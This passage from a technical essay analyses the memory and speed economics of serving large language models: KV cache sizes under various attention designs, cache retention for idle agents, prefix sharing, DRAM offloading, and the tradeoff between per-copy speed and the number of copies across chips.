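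The *TraceLab* data suggests that users notice only a little of the slowdown that long caches should cause. Codex's median writing speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000. For Claude, a measure that includes the delay before the first token hardly changed except at the longest contexts. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because speed in a shared batch depends on the caches of all the copies in it, so other users' long contexts also slow down users with short ones. Zhu and colleagues also point out that model versions and scheduling may explain some of the differences.

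### Waiting agents

An agent produces no tokens while it waits for a tool or a person. If its cache stays in HBM, it takes up space that another copy could use.

If a provider deletes the cache, the chips must process the whole context again when the agent resumes. For Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic alone would take eight H100s about 6 seconds at their peak rate. Providers therefore usually keep caches for a while. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of all input tokens came from a cache.

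Most waits between an agent's requests are short, but the few long ones make up most of the waiting time. Quilici and colleagues measured a median gap of 3.84 seconds, with about 10% of gaps longer than a minute. In the *TraceLab* data, the 4% of tool calls that took more than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. Tools took up about 60% of the time between a user's request and the final answer, and the model's own writing took about 40%.

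People add much longer pauses. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code sessions in their lab lasted 36 minutes at the median and more than 2.6 hours at the upper end. In the production records studied by Chang and colleagues, the model or its tools were running for only 20% of the median session's lifetime. Most idle periods lasted 1 to 10 minutes, but the service kept caches for 5 minutes, so 59% of sessions lost their cache at least once. At Claude Opus 4.6's list prices, rebuilding lost caches would account for almost a third of the total cost.

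Zhu and colleagues calculated how much memory waiting agents use under different time limits on cache storage. They assumed that the server deletes an agent's cache once its wait exceeds the limit.

| Caches kept for | Input found in the cache | Waiting caches for each active one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85% | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 99% | 5.1 |

With a 5-minute limit and all caches in HBM, only about a third of the caches belong to agents that are writing. Of the 11 copies of Mistral Large 2 that fit on eight H100s, about 4 would be writing at any moment. Each of those would write 69 tokens per second instead of 42, because the chips would have fewer caches to read. But total output would fall by 40%, and a million tokens would cost $16 instead of $10.

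For this reason, extra memory is worth more to agents than the limit for full memory suggests. Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, on two of NVIDIA's chips. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but held about twice as much cache (43 million tokens against 22 million), because the weights take up the same space on both. The B300s handled 384 agent sessions at once and had 91% of the input cached in HBM. The B200s, with 196 sessions, had only 73% there and fetched much of the rest from the server's slower ordinary memory.

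Agents that work without people would still wait for tools, but they wouldn't have the longest pauses. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that agents spent most of their time in the model in benchmark runs, although tools took a noticeable share in two of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated 100 sessions running at once. Paused sessions held 96% of the sessions' own cache in a chat service and 73% in the *TraceLab* data, but only 27% in a set of agent benchmarks. At 27%, about 8 of the 11 copies of Mistral Large 2 would be writing at any moment.

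## How far can the memory needed by each copy be reduced?

Mistral Large 2 stores 360 KB of cache per token, while some models released in 2026 store less than 5 KB. Model designers have cut the number of layers that keep a cache, the entries stored per token, the numbers in each entry and the bytes per number. These savings multiply. Engineers who run the models can save more by letting copies share a cache or by moving idle caches out of HBM.

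### Sharing keys and values between heads

In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. With 96 such heads, Mistral Large 2 would store 4.3 MB per token, or 433 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This would cut the figure to 45 KB per token, but it would leave each layer with much less information about the text. Grouped-query attention, which a Google team proposed in 2023, is a compromise. It reduces Mistral's cache to a twelfth of what the original form would need. Neither multi-query nor grouped-query attention adds arithmetic.

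### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024. The model stores a compressed summary from which every head can compute its own keys and values, instead of having the heads share a few.

For each new token, the chip multiplies the token's list of numbers by a table of weights to get a shorter list of 512 numbers, called the latent vector, c. It stores c along with 64 numbers that record the token's position. Each head has two more tables, U and V, which turn c into that head's key, Uc, and value, Vc.

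Rebuilding the keys and values of the whole context at every step would take far too much arithmetic. The chip avoids this by changing the order of the multiplications. Comparing a query q with a key means computing q · (Uc), which equals (Uᵀq) · c, so the chip can convert the query once and compare it directly with all the stored latent vectors. Similarly, it averages the latent vectors first and then multiplies the result by V once.

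DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so it stores 61 × 576 numbers per token, or 70 KB at 16 bits each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention.

Reducing memory this way requires more arithmetic, because each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of the usual 128, and each average involves 512. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention.

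This changes what limits decoding at long contexts. For each cached token, a head does 2 × 576 operations to compare and 2 × 512 to average, or 2,176. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, which all use the same 1,152 bytes, so attention does about 242 operations per byte, compared with 12 for Mistral Large 2. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so DeepSeek-V3's attention arithmetic takes almost as long as reading the cache. If the model checks two drafted tokens in one pass, it does 484 operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the limit. As with grouped-query attention, a larger batch doesn't change the ratio.

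The balance depends on the model and the chip. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu, notes that DeepSeek chose its number of heads to suit the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Zhipu used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, to reduce the arithmetic in decoding. Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads, and in Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack, memory bandwidth still limits its decoding at 8,000 tokens of context. But when the chips also process new prompts between decoding steps, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit falls from 869 at 8,000 tokens to 130 at 25,000.

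Latent attention can also reduce quality. Zhipu first found that it scored 4.4 points lower than grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 5 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test. A change to the training method closed much of the gap. *GLM-5* describes the result as a match, although the version with fewer heads was still about 2 points behind on both tests.

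Latent models have a further drawback when several chips serve one model. Eight chips can each hold one of Mistral's 8 key-value heads, but all the heads in a latent model need the same vector. If the chips divide the heads among them, each chip must store the entire cache. Providers can avoid this duplication by giving each chip different AI copies to handle, or by splitting each context among the chips.

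### Storing or reading less of the text

Sliding-window attention limits a layer to the most recent tokens, such as the last 128 or 4,096. The layer can then discard everything older, so its cache stops growing. Information from further back can still reach it, but only through other layers.

Linear attention also has a fixed size, but it keeps a summary of the entire text. Each head stores a table of numbers, S, and updates it for every token. In Gated DeltaNet, the version in Alibaba's recent Qwen models, the chip first fades the old table by multiplying it by a number α between 0 and 1. It uses the new token's key k to look up the value already stored under that key, and then writes in part of the difference from the new value v:

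S_new = αS + β k (v − αSᵀk)ᵀ

Here β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. The chip reads from the table by multiplying Sᵀ by the query. The table never grows, but it can't keep every detail of a long text.

Designers therefore combine linear layers with ordinary ones, whose cache grows, and several teams have settled on three linear layers for each ordinary one. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, a ratio of one to one wastes memory and seven to one loses recall. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a November 2026 model with the same ratio of three to one. The model uses Kimi Delta Attention, which can fade different rows of the table at different rates.

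Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, also uses this method. It has 69 linear layers and 24 latent ones, according to SemiAnalysis, whereas all 61 layers of Kimi K2.5 were latent (LMSYS, 2026). K3 is almost three times as large as K2.5, but its cache grows by only about 28 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for K2.5 at the same precision.

K3 also needs memory for its fixed tables. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) assumes 96 heads per layer with tables of 128 × 128 numbers, or about 217 MB per copy. Below roughly 8,000 tokens, these tables are larger than the cache. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 24 GiB in total, about a quarter of what 93 latent layers would need. The paper compares the total with 2.5 TiB for a model of the same depth with ordinary attention in every layer. That comparison gives a hundredfold saving, which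 is misleading because the leading open models had already stopped storing separate keys and values for every head.

The evidence on quality looks contradictory at first. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three models with 25 billion weights, each trained from scratch. The one with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for full attention and 51.2% for a similar mix with sliding windows. Zhipu instead started from a finished 9-billion-weight model, replaced the attention in half its layers and trained it further. It then tested the results on texts of 128,000 tokens:

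| Attention in half the layers | RULER (finding and combining facts) | RepoQA (finding code) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, as before | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Sliding window, every other layer | 44.9 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window, layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet, simplified to reuse more of the old weights | 67.0 | 58.5 |

The difference probably comes from both the training and the tests. A model trained from scratch can learn to work with a summary, while a converted model has to change how it already works. But Alibaba's nine benchmarks mostly use short texts, so they barely test whether a model can find one detail in a long text, which an agent with 100,000 tokens in its context needs to do.

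Sparse attention keeps every token in memory but reads only some of them. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only those with the highest scores. This saves bandwidth and arithmetic but makes the cache slightly larger, because the indexer needs its own keys.

Zhipu tested the method on another of its models, and the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell by only 0.35 points from 79.2. The method deletes no tokens, but its indexer can still overlook one that full attention would have used, so *GLM-5* goes too far in calling it "lossless by construction". In tests of the GLM-5 base model, the score rose by 6 points on one long-text benchmark and fell by 3 on another.

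Qwen3.8 uses sparse attention in the quarter of its layers that keep a growing cache. In decoding at a million tokens, attention in these layers ran 4.9 times as fast as with full attention. The whole model speeds up by less, because the other work in each decoding step takes as long as before.

### Merging tokens and sharing a cache across layers

DeepSeek-V4 shrinks the cache by merging neighboring tokens into single entries. In about half of its layers, it merges every 4 tokens, and an indexer selects which entries to read. In the other half, it merges every 128 tokens and reads all the entries. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

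*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the settings needed to calculate the memory used per token. Each entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value. 64 of them take 2 bytes each and the rest take 1 byte each, for a total of 576 bytes. In layers that merge 4 tokens, the indexer's key adds 64 bytes, so each layer stores 640 / 4 = 160 bytes per token. Layers that merge 128 tokens each store 576 / 128 = 4.5 bytes per token. The 61 layers of the larger model, V4-Pro, add up to about 4.9 KB per token. This agrees with DeepSeek's estimate of about 2% of the memory that a common grouped-query design needs at a million tokens.

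*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces memory further by letting layers reuse each other's caches. Only 4 of the model's 40 layers store a long-range cache of their own. Three of them store one entry for every 2 tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. At 4 bits per number, an entry and its indexer key take 356 bytes, so the long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token.

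DeepSeek reports that the new model performs better than V4-Flash, whose cache is four times as large. This doesn't show that the compression is harmless, because the new model also has almost twice as many weights and better training data.

### Fewer bits per number

Storing the cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16 halves its size, and using 4 bits halves it again, apart from some overhead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses an extra byte for every 16 numbers to record their scale, so each number effectively takes 4.5 bits. The chip converts the numbers back to a larger format before calculating with them, so the smaller format saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

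Zhao and colleagues say low-bit caches have a minimal effect on quality, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the effect marginal. But DeepSeek had to train the model with the 4-bit format, and it kept the most recent 128 tokens at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

### How much the caches have shrunk

The table covers only the part of the cache that grows with the text. The figures for GLM-5 and V4-Pro are calculated from the models' published settings.

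| Model | Main method | Bits per number | KB per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 16 | 516 | 52 GB | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 16 | 328 | 33 GB | Zhao and colleagues |
| GLM-5, without indexer keys | Latent, sparse reading | 16 | about 92 | 9.2 GB | *GLM-5* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 16 | 70 | 7.0 GB | Zhao and colleagues |
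| Kimi K2.6 | Latent | 8 | 35 | 3.5 GB | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 | Latent and linear | 16 | about 28 | 2.8 GB | SGLang |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Merged tokens, sparse reading | mostly 8 | about 4.9 | 0.5 GB | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merged tokens, shared layers | 4 | 0.89 | 0.09 GB | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

SGLang's figure for Kimi K3 is per GPU, because each chip may have to hold the whole cache.

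With Mistral Large 2, eight H100s had 396 GB left for caches, enough for 11 copies with 100,000 tokens each. The same space would hold 56 caches of that length for DeepSeek-V3, about 800 for V4-Pro and more than 4,000 for V4.1-Flash. The models' weights differ in size, so these are not the numbers of copies that eight H100s could serve.

The newest designs also raise the speed limit for a full memory, because the chips no longer have to read everything at each step. At 100,000 tokens, a copy of V4-Pro stores about 500 MB but reads only about 84 MB per step, mostly indexer keys. Eight hundred copies would read 67 GB of cache per step, compared with roughly 800 GB of weights if most weights take half a byte each. Weights would then make up most of the data read, as they do in short chats, and batching shares that reading among all the copies.

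These are all open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the cache sizes of their best models, so forecasters have to assume a size, and the plausible sizes span a factor of several hundred.

### One prefix, many copies

Early serving software reserved a continuous stretch of memory for the longest text a copy might produce. If it reserved space for 128,000 tokens and the copy used only 10,000, 92% of the space was wasted. The program vLLM introduced paged allocation, which divides the memory into small blocks, gives a copy another block only when it needs one, and keeps a list of where each copy's blocks are. With 16-token blocks, a copy wastes space for at most 15 tokens.

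The lists also let copies share blocks. If two texts begin with the same tokens, their caches for that part are identical, so both lists can point to the same blocks. The match has to start at the first token. A different date at the top of the instructions changes the cache for everything after it.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent based on Mistral Large 2 share a prefix of 50,000 tokens, such as instructions and a codebase, and each has another 5,000 tokens of its own. The prefix takes up 18 GB, and each copy's own tokens take up 1.8 GB. Storing the prefix once instead of 1,000 times reduces the total memory needed from 19.8 TB (1,000 × 19.8 GB) to 1.8 TB (18 GB + 1,000 × 1.8 GB).

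Even when all the copies share the same stored blocks of the prefix, ordinary attention software reads those blocks separately for each copy at every step. To avoid this, the software has to collect the queries from all the copies in a batch and compare them with each part of the prefix while that part is on the processor. The table shows the ideal speeds on GB200 racks, each with 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth.

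| Arrangement | Racks | Cache stored | Cache read per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 2 | 19.8 TB | 19.8 TB | 57 | 28,000 |
| Storage shared | 1 | 1.8 TB | 19.8 TB | 29 | 29,000 |
| Storage and reads shared | 1 | 1.8 TB | 1.8 TB | 279 | 279,000 |

Sharing only the storage lets all 1,000 copies fit in one rack, but they run at half the speed and the rack produces almost no more tokens than before. Sharing the reads as well makes the copies almost ten times as fast. The arithmetic isn't shared, because each copy has its own queries, but at the rack's 16-bit peak it would take about 2.7 milliseconds per step, less than the 3.6 milliseconds of reading. The calculation leaves out communication and assumes that the rack needs only one copy of the prefix, although in practice each group of chips that handles its own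 set of agents needs one.

Sharing saves less memory with other models. With Kimi K3, all the copies can use one cache for the prefix in the 24 latent layers, but each copy needs its own 217 MB of tables for the linear layers because it keeps overwriting them. The 1,000 copies would need about 1.7 TB without sharing and 360 GB with it, so sharing cuts the memory needed by a factor of five instead of eleven.

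Linear layers also make it harder to start from a shared prefix. A server can cut off an ordinary cache at any token, but it can resume a linear layer only from a point where it saved the table. Quilici and colleagues report that saving the tables unconditionally in AMD's serving software reduced throughput by 17.5% when no request reused them. Saving them at wider intervals avoided the loss.

### Moving idle caches out of HBM

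While an agent waits, the server can move its cache out of HBM to ordinary memory (DRAM) or a solid-state drive, then bring it back when the agent resumes. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, reloading a 32,000-token prefix from DRAM took about 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to recompute it.

Small caches are much cheaper to store between requests. DeepSeek keeps the long-range caches of V4.1-Flash on drives for at least 72 hours, so the chips don't have to process the whole context again when a user returns the next day. The uncompressed windows of recent tokens would take up too much space on the drives, so the company keeps them for only a few minutes, in a tenth of each server's DRAM. If a window is missing, the chips rebuild it approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. Rebuilding it exactly would require processing 128 tokens multiplied by the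 number of layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the approximation barely affects answer quality.

### AgentX

AgentX, SemiAnalysis' 2026 benchmark, tests how well these methods work together. It replays the company's 393 Claude Code sessions with open models on more than 1,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips of various types. Each run keeps a fixed number of sessions active on one deployment for an hour. The replays keep the original pauses, capped at five minutes, and start subagents (helpers with their own contexts) at the same points. Synthetic text replaces the private content but repeats in the same pattern, so a server has the same chances to reuse its caches.

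In the comparison of B200s and B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro, DRAM compensated for much of the B200s' smaller HBM capacity. The B200s read cached data from DRAM for almost 20% of the input, compared with only 1.4% for the B300s. For the same model, a change to vLLM that moved caches to DRAM raised output by 82% and cut the average response time by 47%, compared with recomputing prefixes that no longer fit in HBM.

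DRAM is not always a good substitute for HBM. On the older H200, which has less HBM, relying on DRAM made delays unreasonably long as the number of users grew. With MiniMax M3, another open model, NVIDIA's best results with more than 20 sessions all used DRAM. None of AMD's did, because transfers in AMD's version of vLLM were inefficient.

A server also has to send each request to the chips that hold its cache. In one test of MiniMax M3 on GB200s, four groups of chips each held a quarter of the caches. The server sometimes sent a session's request to the wrong group, which then had to recompute everything. Only 29% of the input came from a cache, although 96% could have.

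Some of the largest gains came from fixing software. In a test with 48 sessions of DeepSeek V4, AMD's serving program originally reused 5.6% of the input. It found matching prefixes but couldn't use them because it had discarded the short windows of recent tokens. Keeping selected windows raised reuse to 96%.

The HBM capacities in the benchmark also suggest that servers used much more memory per token than V4's design requires. Eight B300s have roughly 770 GB more HBM than eight B200s and held about 21 million more tokens, or about 37 KB per additional token, compared with the design's 4.9 KB. The windows are a likely reason, since *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that they take up about eight times as much space as the compressed cache if a server keeps them for every token. A later change to LMCache, a program for storing caches outside HBM, cut storage per token almost twentyfold by keeping only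 the useful parts.

Many of these figures come from developers testing their own changes on different chips and models, so they can't be added together. Speed tests can also miss serious errors. One program that moved caches between chips put them in the wrong places, and the model then found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in long texts. After the fix, it found all 128.

The five-minute limit on pauses makes the test easier in one respect, because the server has to store an agent's cache much longer when people leave the agent for an hour. Such caches would probably go on solid-state drives, which AgentX doesn't yet test.

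## How many slow copies must be given up to make one copy faster?

A company can speed up its copies by putting fewer of them in each serving group, so the chips have less cache to read and fewer results to exchange. It can also add chips to each group, so each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. Either way, the same hardware runs fewer copies. One copy at double speed usually replaces more than two slow ones, so total throughput falls. The hardware also limits how fast a copy can run, however many others the company gives up.

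### Smaller blocks on more chips

In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt worked out a simple exchange rate between speed and copies. It starts from the multiplications by tables of weights that make up nearly all of a forward pass. Suppose a company cuts each table into square blocks of m × m weights, gives each chip one block, and advances b copies together. With 16-bit numbers, each chip has three jobs in every multiplication:

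- receive b lists of m numbers from other chips and send b lists on, which is 4 × m × b bytes
- read its weights from memory, and read and write those lists there, which is 2 × m² + 4 × m × b bytes
- perform 2 × m² × b operations

The amount of arithmetic depends on the product of three lengths (m, m and b), while the amount of data depends on products of only two. Suppose the arithmetic initially takes as long as moving the data. If the company divides both m and b by k, each chip has 1/k³ as much arithmetic but 1/k² as much data to move. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the multiplication takes 1/k² of the original time, and utilisation falls to 1/k.

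The smaller blocks spread each table over k² times as many chips, so the company can set up only 1/k² as many groups. Each group serves 1/k as many copies. In total, the company gives up k³ slow copies for each copy that runs k² times as fast. The table shows the results for 1,000 copies that start at 50 tokens per second.

| k | Chips per group | Copies on the same chips | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Cost per token |
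|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 1× |
| 2 | 4× | 125 | 200 | 25,000 | 2× |
| 5 | 25× | 8 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 5× |

Under this rule, a copy that runs 25 times as fast costs only five times as much per token, and the company could choose an even larger k. Erdil asks why, if this is true, providers don't serve their models much faster.

Steinhardt's formula is based on the assumptions that every operation benefits from batching and that only arithmetic, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth can limit the speed. The first isn't true of attention with long contexts. Low bandwidth between chips doesn't break the formula by itself, because the amount of data sent also falls to 1/k². But every message takes a microsecond or two to arrive, however short it is. Steinhardt knew that this delay would stop the speed-up at some point, but left it out of the formula.

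An A100 reaches that point very early. At k = 1, the formula gives blocks about 470 weights wide, batches of about 470 copies and 0.7 microseconds per multiplication. But according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post, any matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds because of delays in its caches and in starting each program. The A100 therefore can't achieve the formula's time even at k = 1, let alone the 0.03 microseconds required at k = 5. The post also says that a multiplication with good utilisation takes at least 100 microseconds. With 200 of them in a row, a token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits a copy to about 50 tokens per second.

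Merging the forward pass into one program removes some of the delay inside the chip. It doesn't remove the delay between chips.

### What each exchange between chips adds

When several chips share a multiplication, each of them usually ends up with only part of every sum. They have to add the parts together and give every chip the result before the next multiplication can start. This collective operation is called an all-reduce. In Erdil's simple model, which ignores the KV cache, the time per token is

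2 × L × n × t × (√G − 1) + the larger of (p × N / (G × B)) and (2 × N × b / (G × C))

The first part is the delay, where L is the number of layers, n is the number of exchanges per layer, and t is the time a message takes to get from one chip to the next, about 1 microsecond. Erdil sets n at 4, one for each of the four multiplications that have to run in order in each layer. The second part is the earlier formula for one chip, with the reading and the arithmetic divided among G chips.

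The square root appears because a large group of chips splits each table along both its length and width, so only about √G chips take part in any one exchange. If those chips form a ring, passing the partial sums around it takes √G − 1 steps, and passing the result around takes another √G − 1.

Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights from memory but lengthens the delay. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s, using Erdil's rounded specifications, a rental price of $2 per hour and the critical batch size of about 300.

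| Chips per group | Reading weights | Delay | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4 ms | 0.3 ms | 46 | 151 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 153 | 38 | $0.10 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 218 | 19 | $0.14 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 | 12 | $0.20 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 | 5 | $0.60 |

The first increases in speed require giving up even fewer copies than under Steinhardt's rule, because this formula leaves out the time for moving the copies' own numbers. Going from 2 chips per group to 16 replaces eight copies with one that is 4.7 times as fast. Going from 16 to 26 makes each copy only 7% faster and each token 50% more expensive. Beyond 26 chips, the copies get slower and each token costs even more.

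So there is a best group size even for a customer who doesn't care about cost. Erdil finds it by setting the derivative of the token time to zero:

best number of chips = (p × N / (L × n × t × B))^(2/3)

For Llama 3 70B, one chip would need about 43 milliseconds to read all the weights, and L × n × t is 320 exchanges of 1 microsecond each, or 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is about 134, and 134^(2/3) is about 26. Putting this back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token:

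3 × (L × n × t)^(2/3) × (p × N / B)^(1/3) − 2 × L × n × t

Erdil calculates these limits for five models on H100s. The architecture of GPT-4 comes from a leak, not from OpenAI.

| Model | Chips per group | Highest speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 |

In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, or 41% and 64% of the formula's limits. Since the formula has no fitted constants and providers also have to consider cost, this is fairly good agreement.

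Some changes to the model or the software would raise the limits. A few models, such as Google's PaLM, run the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer at the same time, which can reduce n from 4 to 2. The formula also assumes that chips do nothing while they wait for results, but they could use that time to load the next weights into their on-chip memory. Erdil estimates that about 35 chips together have enough on-chip memory to hold a whole layer of Llama 2 70B, a similar model.

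### Why top speed is cheap only in the simple model

At the best group size for a large model, the delay is about twice as long as the reading, so the whole step takes about three times as long as the reading alone. At the critical batch size, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The arithmetic units are therefore busy for about a third of the step, and a token costs about three times the minimum (2.6 times for Llama 3 70B).

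Erdil points out that this is unrealistic, because the simple model assumes the links between chips have unlimited bandwidth. In each exchange, the chips must send a list of numbers for every copy. Unlike the weights, these lists can't be shared, so doubling the number of copies doubles the data sent.

Suppose a model uses lists of 10,000 numbers and eight H100s exchange them for 100 copies. With the shortest-delay protocol, sending the data takes about 16 microseconds per exchange, on top of the fixed delay. With 300 copies, it takes about 47 microseconds, which adds 15 milliseconds per token over 320 exchanges. In the simple model, the entire step takes only 4.3 milliseconds.

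A provider that wants faster copies must therefore use a batch smaller than the critical batch size. Fewer copies then share each read of the weights, so each token costs more. In Erdil's full model, one efficient arrangement for 16-bit Llama 3 70B runs 127 copies on eight H100s at 69 tokens per second each, for $0.52 per million tokens. That is almost five times the cost of the arithmetic alone, which Erdil puts at $0.11 after allowing for chips that don't sustain their peak rate. In the simple model, a copy could run more than twice as fast for less than half the price.

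The full model also uses more realistic delays. An exchange starts at 6.8 microseconds, and each further chip in the same machine adds 1.2 microseconds. Each doubling of the number of machines adds 10 microseconds, so exchanges take considerably longer when a group spans several eight-chip machines. Starting each program takes about 4 microseconds. The model's top speed for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights is 152 tokens per second, about half what the simple formula gives for the same weights.

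The H100's faster memory and arithmetic raise this limit by only 15% over the A100's, which is 132 tokens per second in the full model.

### Larger models and the square-root rule

The minus term in the formula for the shortest time per token matters little for large models. Without it, the time is proportional to the number of layers to the power of 2/3 times the number of weights to the power of 1/3. Designers of dense models have tended to increase the number of layers roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights, N. Since N^(1/4 × 2/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2), the time per token then grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed.

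Without parallel chips, a model four times as large would run at a quarter of the speed. In practice it slows down less than that, because its provider can divide the weights among more chips before communication between them becomes the main source of delay.

The best test comes from Google's measurements of three PaLM models on TPU v4 chips. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) reports times for many combinations of batch size and chip count. Erdil reads the shortest times off the paper's chart. The last column below shows the smallest model's time scaled up by the square-root rule.

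| Model | Shortest time per token | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| PaLM 62B | 13 ms | 11 ms |
| PaLM 540B | 32 ms | 33 ms |

Pope and colleagues estimated an approximate square-root relationship from their data. Erdil starts from Llama 3 8B's speed of 400 tokens per second and estimates 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both estimates are close to the speeds that providers offered on NVIDIA hardware.

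Erdil admits that this agreement is partly luck. The simple model leaves out several things that should slow large models down more, and they seem roughly to cancel out. The rule also applies only to dense models with the usual proportions. For a given number of weights, a deep model is slower than a wide one. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the weights and the time per token. Doubling the width quadruples the weights but makes the time only about 60% longer, because the extra weights can go on extra chips, while extra layers must run one after another.

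### Which limit matters depends on the context

Erdil concludes that with short contexts, network delay limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. In the formula for large models, halving the delay cuts the shortest time per token by 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by 21%. For example, Groq's chips, which keep the weights in SRAM, have up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but ran models only two to three times as fast as the best provider using NVIDIA chips.

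Long contexts reverse this, because each copy adds its own cache to the data that must be read but hardly anything to the delay. The table compares 60 copies of Mistral Large 2 on 32 H100s with very short contexts and with 100,000 tokens each, which almost fills the memory. It uses the simple formula with the caches added to the weights.

| Context | Reading | Delay | Time per token | With twice the memory bandwidth | With half the delay |
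|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 2.3 ms | 3.3 ms | 5.6 ms | 4.4 ms | 3.9 ms |
| 100,000 tokens | 22.4 ms | 3.3 ms | 25.7 ms | 14.5 ms | 24.1 ms |

In the second row, halving the delay saves 6%, while doubling the bandwidth saves 44%. Adding chips also works better, because it shortens the reading, which still takes much longer than the delay.

The reversal depends on how much cache the group reads, which depends on the number of copies, the model's design and the length of the text. A single copy of Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context reads only 15% more data than one with an empty context. A full batch also reads little more if the model's caches are very small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads about 84 MB of cache per copy at this length, compared with 36 GB for Mistral, so delay can remain the main limit even for agents with long contexts.

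### How short can the delay become?

Erdil's limits depend on a delay that grows with the number of chips. A later study by NVIDIA researchers, *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the delay stops growing once a group reaches 16 chips, and finds much higher limits. Much as Erdil does, the study adds the time for exchanges to the larger of the reading time and the arithmetic time. It counts three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in groups of 16 to 128 chips, the largest size it allows.

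The table gives their highest speeds for one copy with a context of about 4,000 tokens. The hypothetical chip has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, uses 8-bit arithmetic, and is similar to half of an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU.

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

For Llama 3 70B, the highest speed in the NVIDIA study is nine times Erdil's limit. The study's weights take up half as much space and its chips are somewhat faster, but most of the gap comes from faster exchanges between chips. An exchange among 26 chips takes about 8 microseconds in Erdil's simple model, compared with 1.5 in the NVIDIA study. Even in that study, delay accounts for about 70% of the time per token on 128 chips.

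The figures for DeepSeek-V3 look too low for a lone copy, because a mixture-of-experts model has to read only the experts it uses for each token. At 52 tokens per second, eight of these chips can read about 615 GB per token, nearly the whole model.

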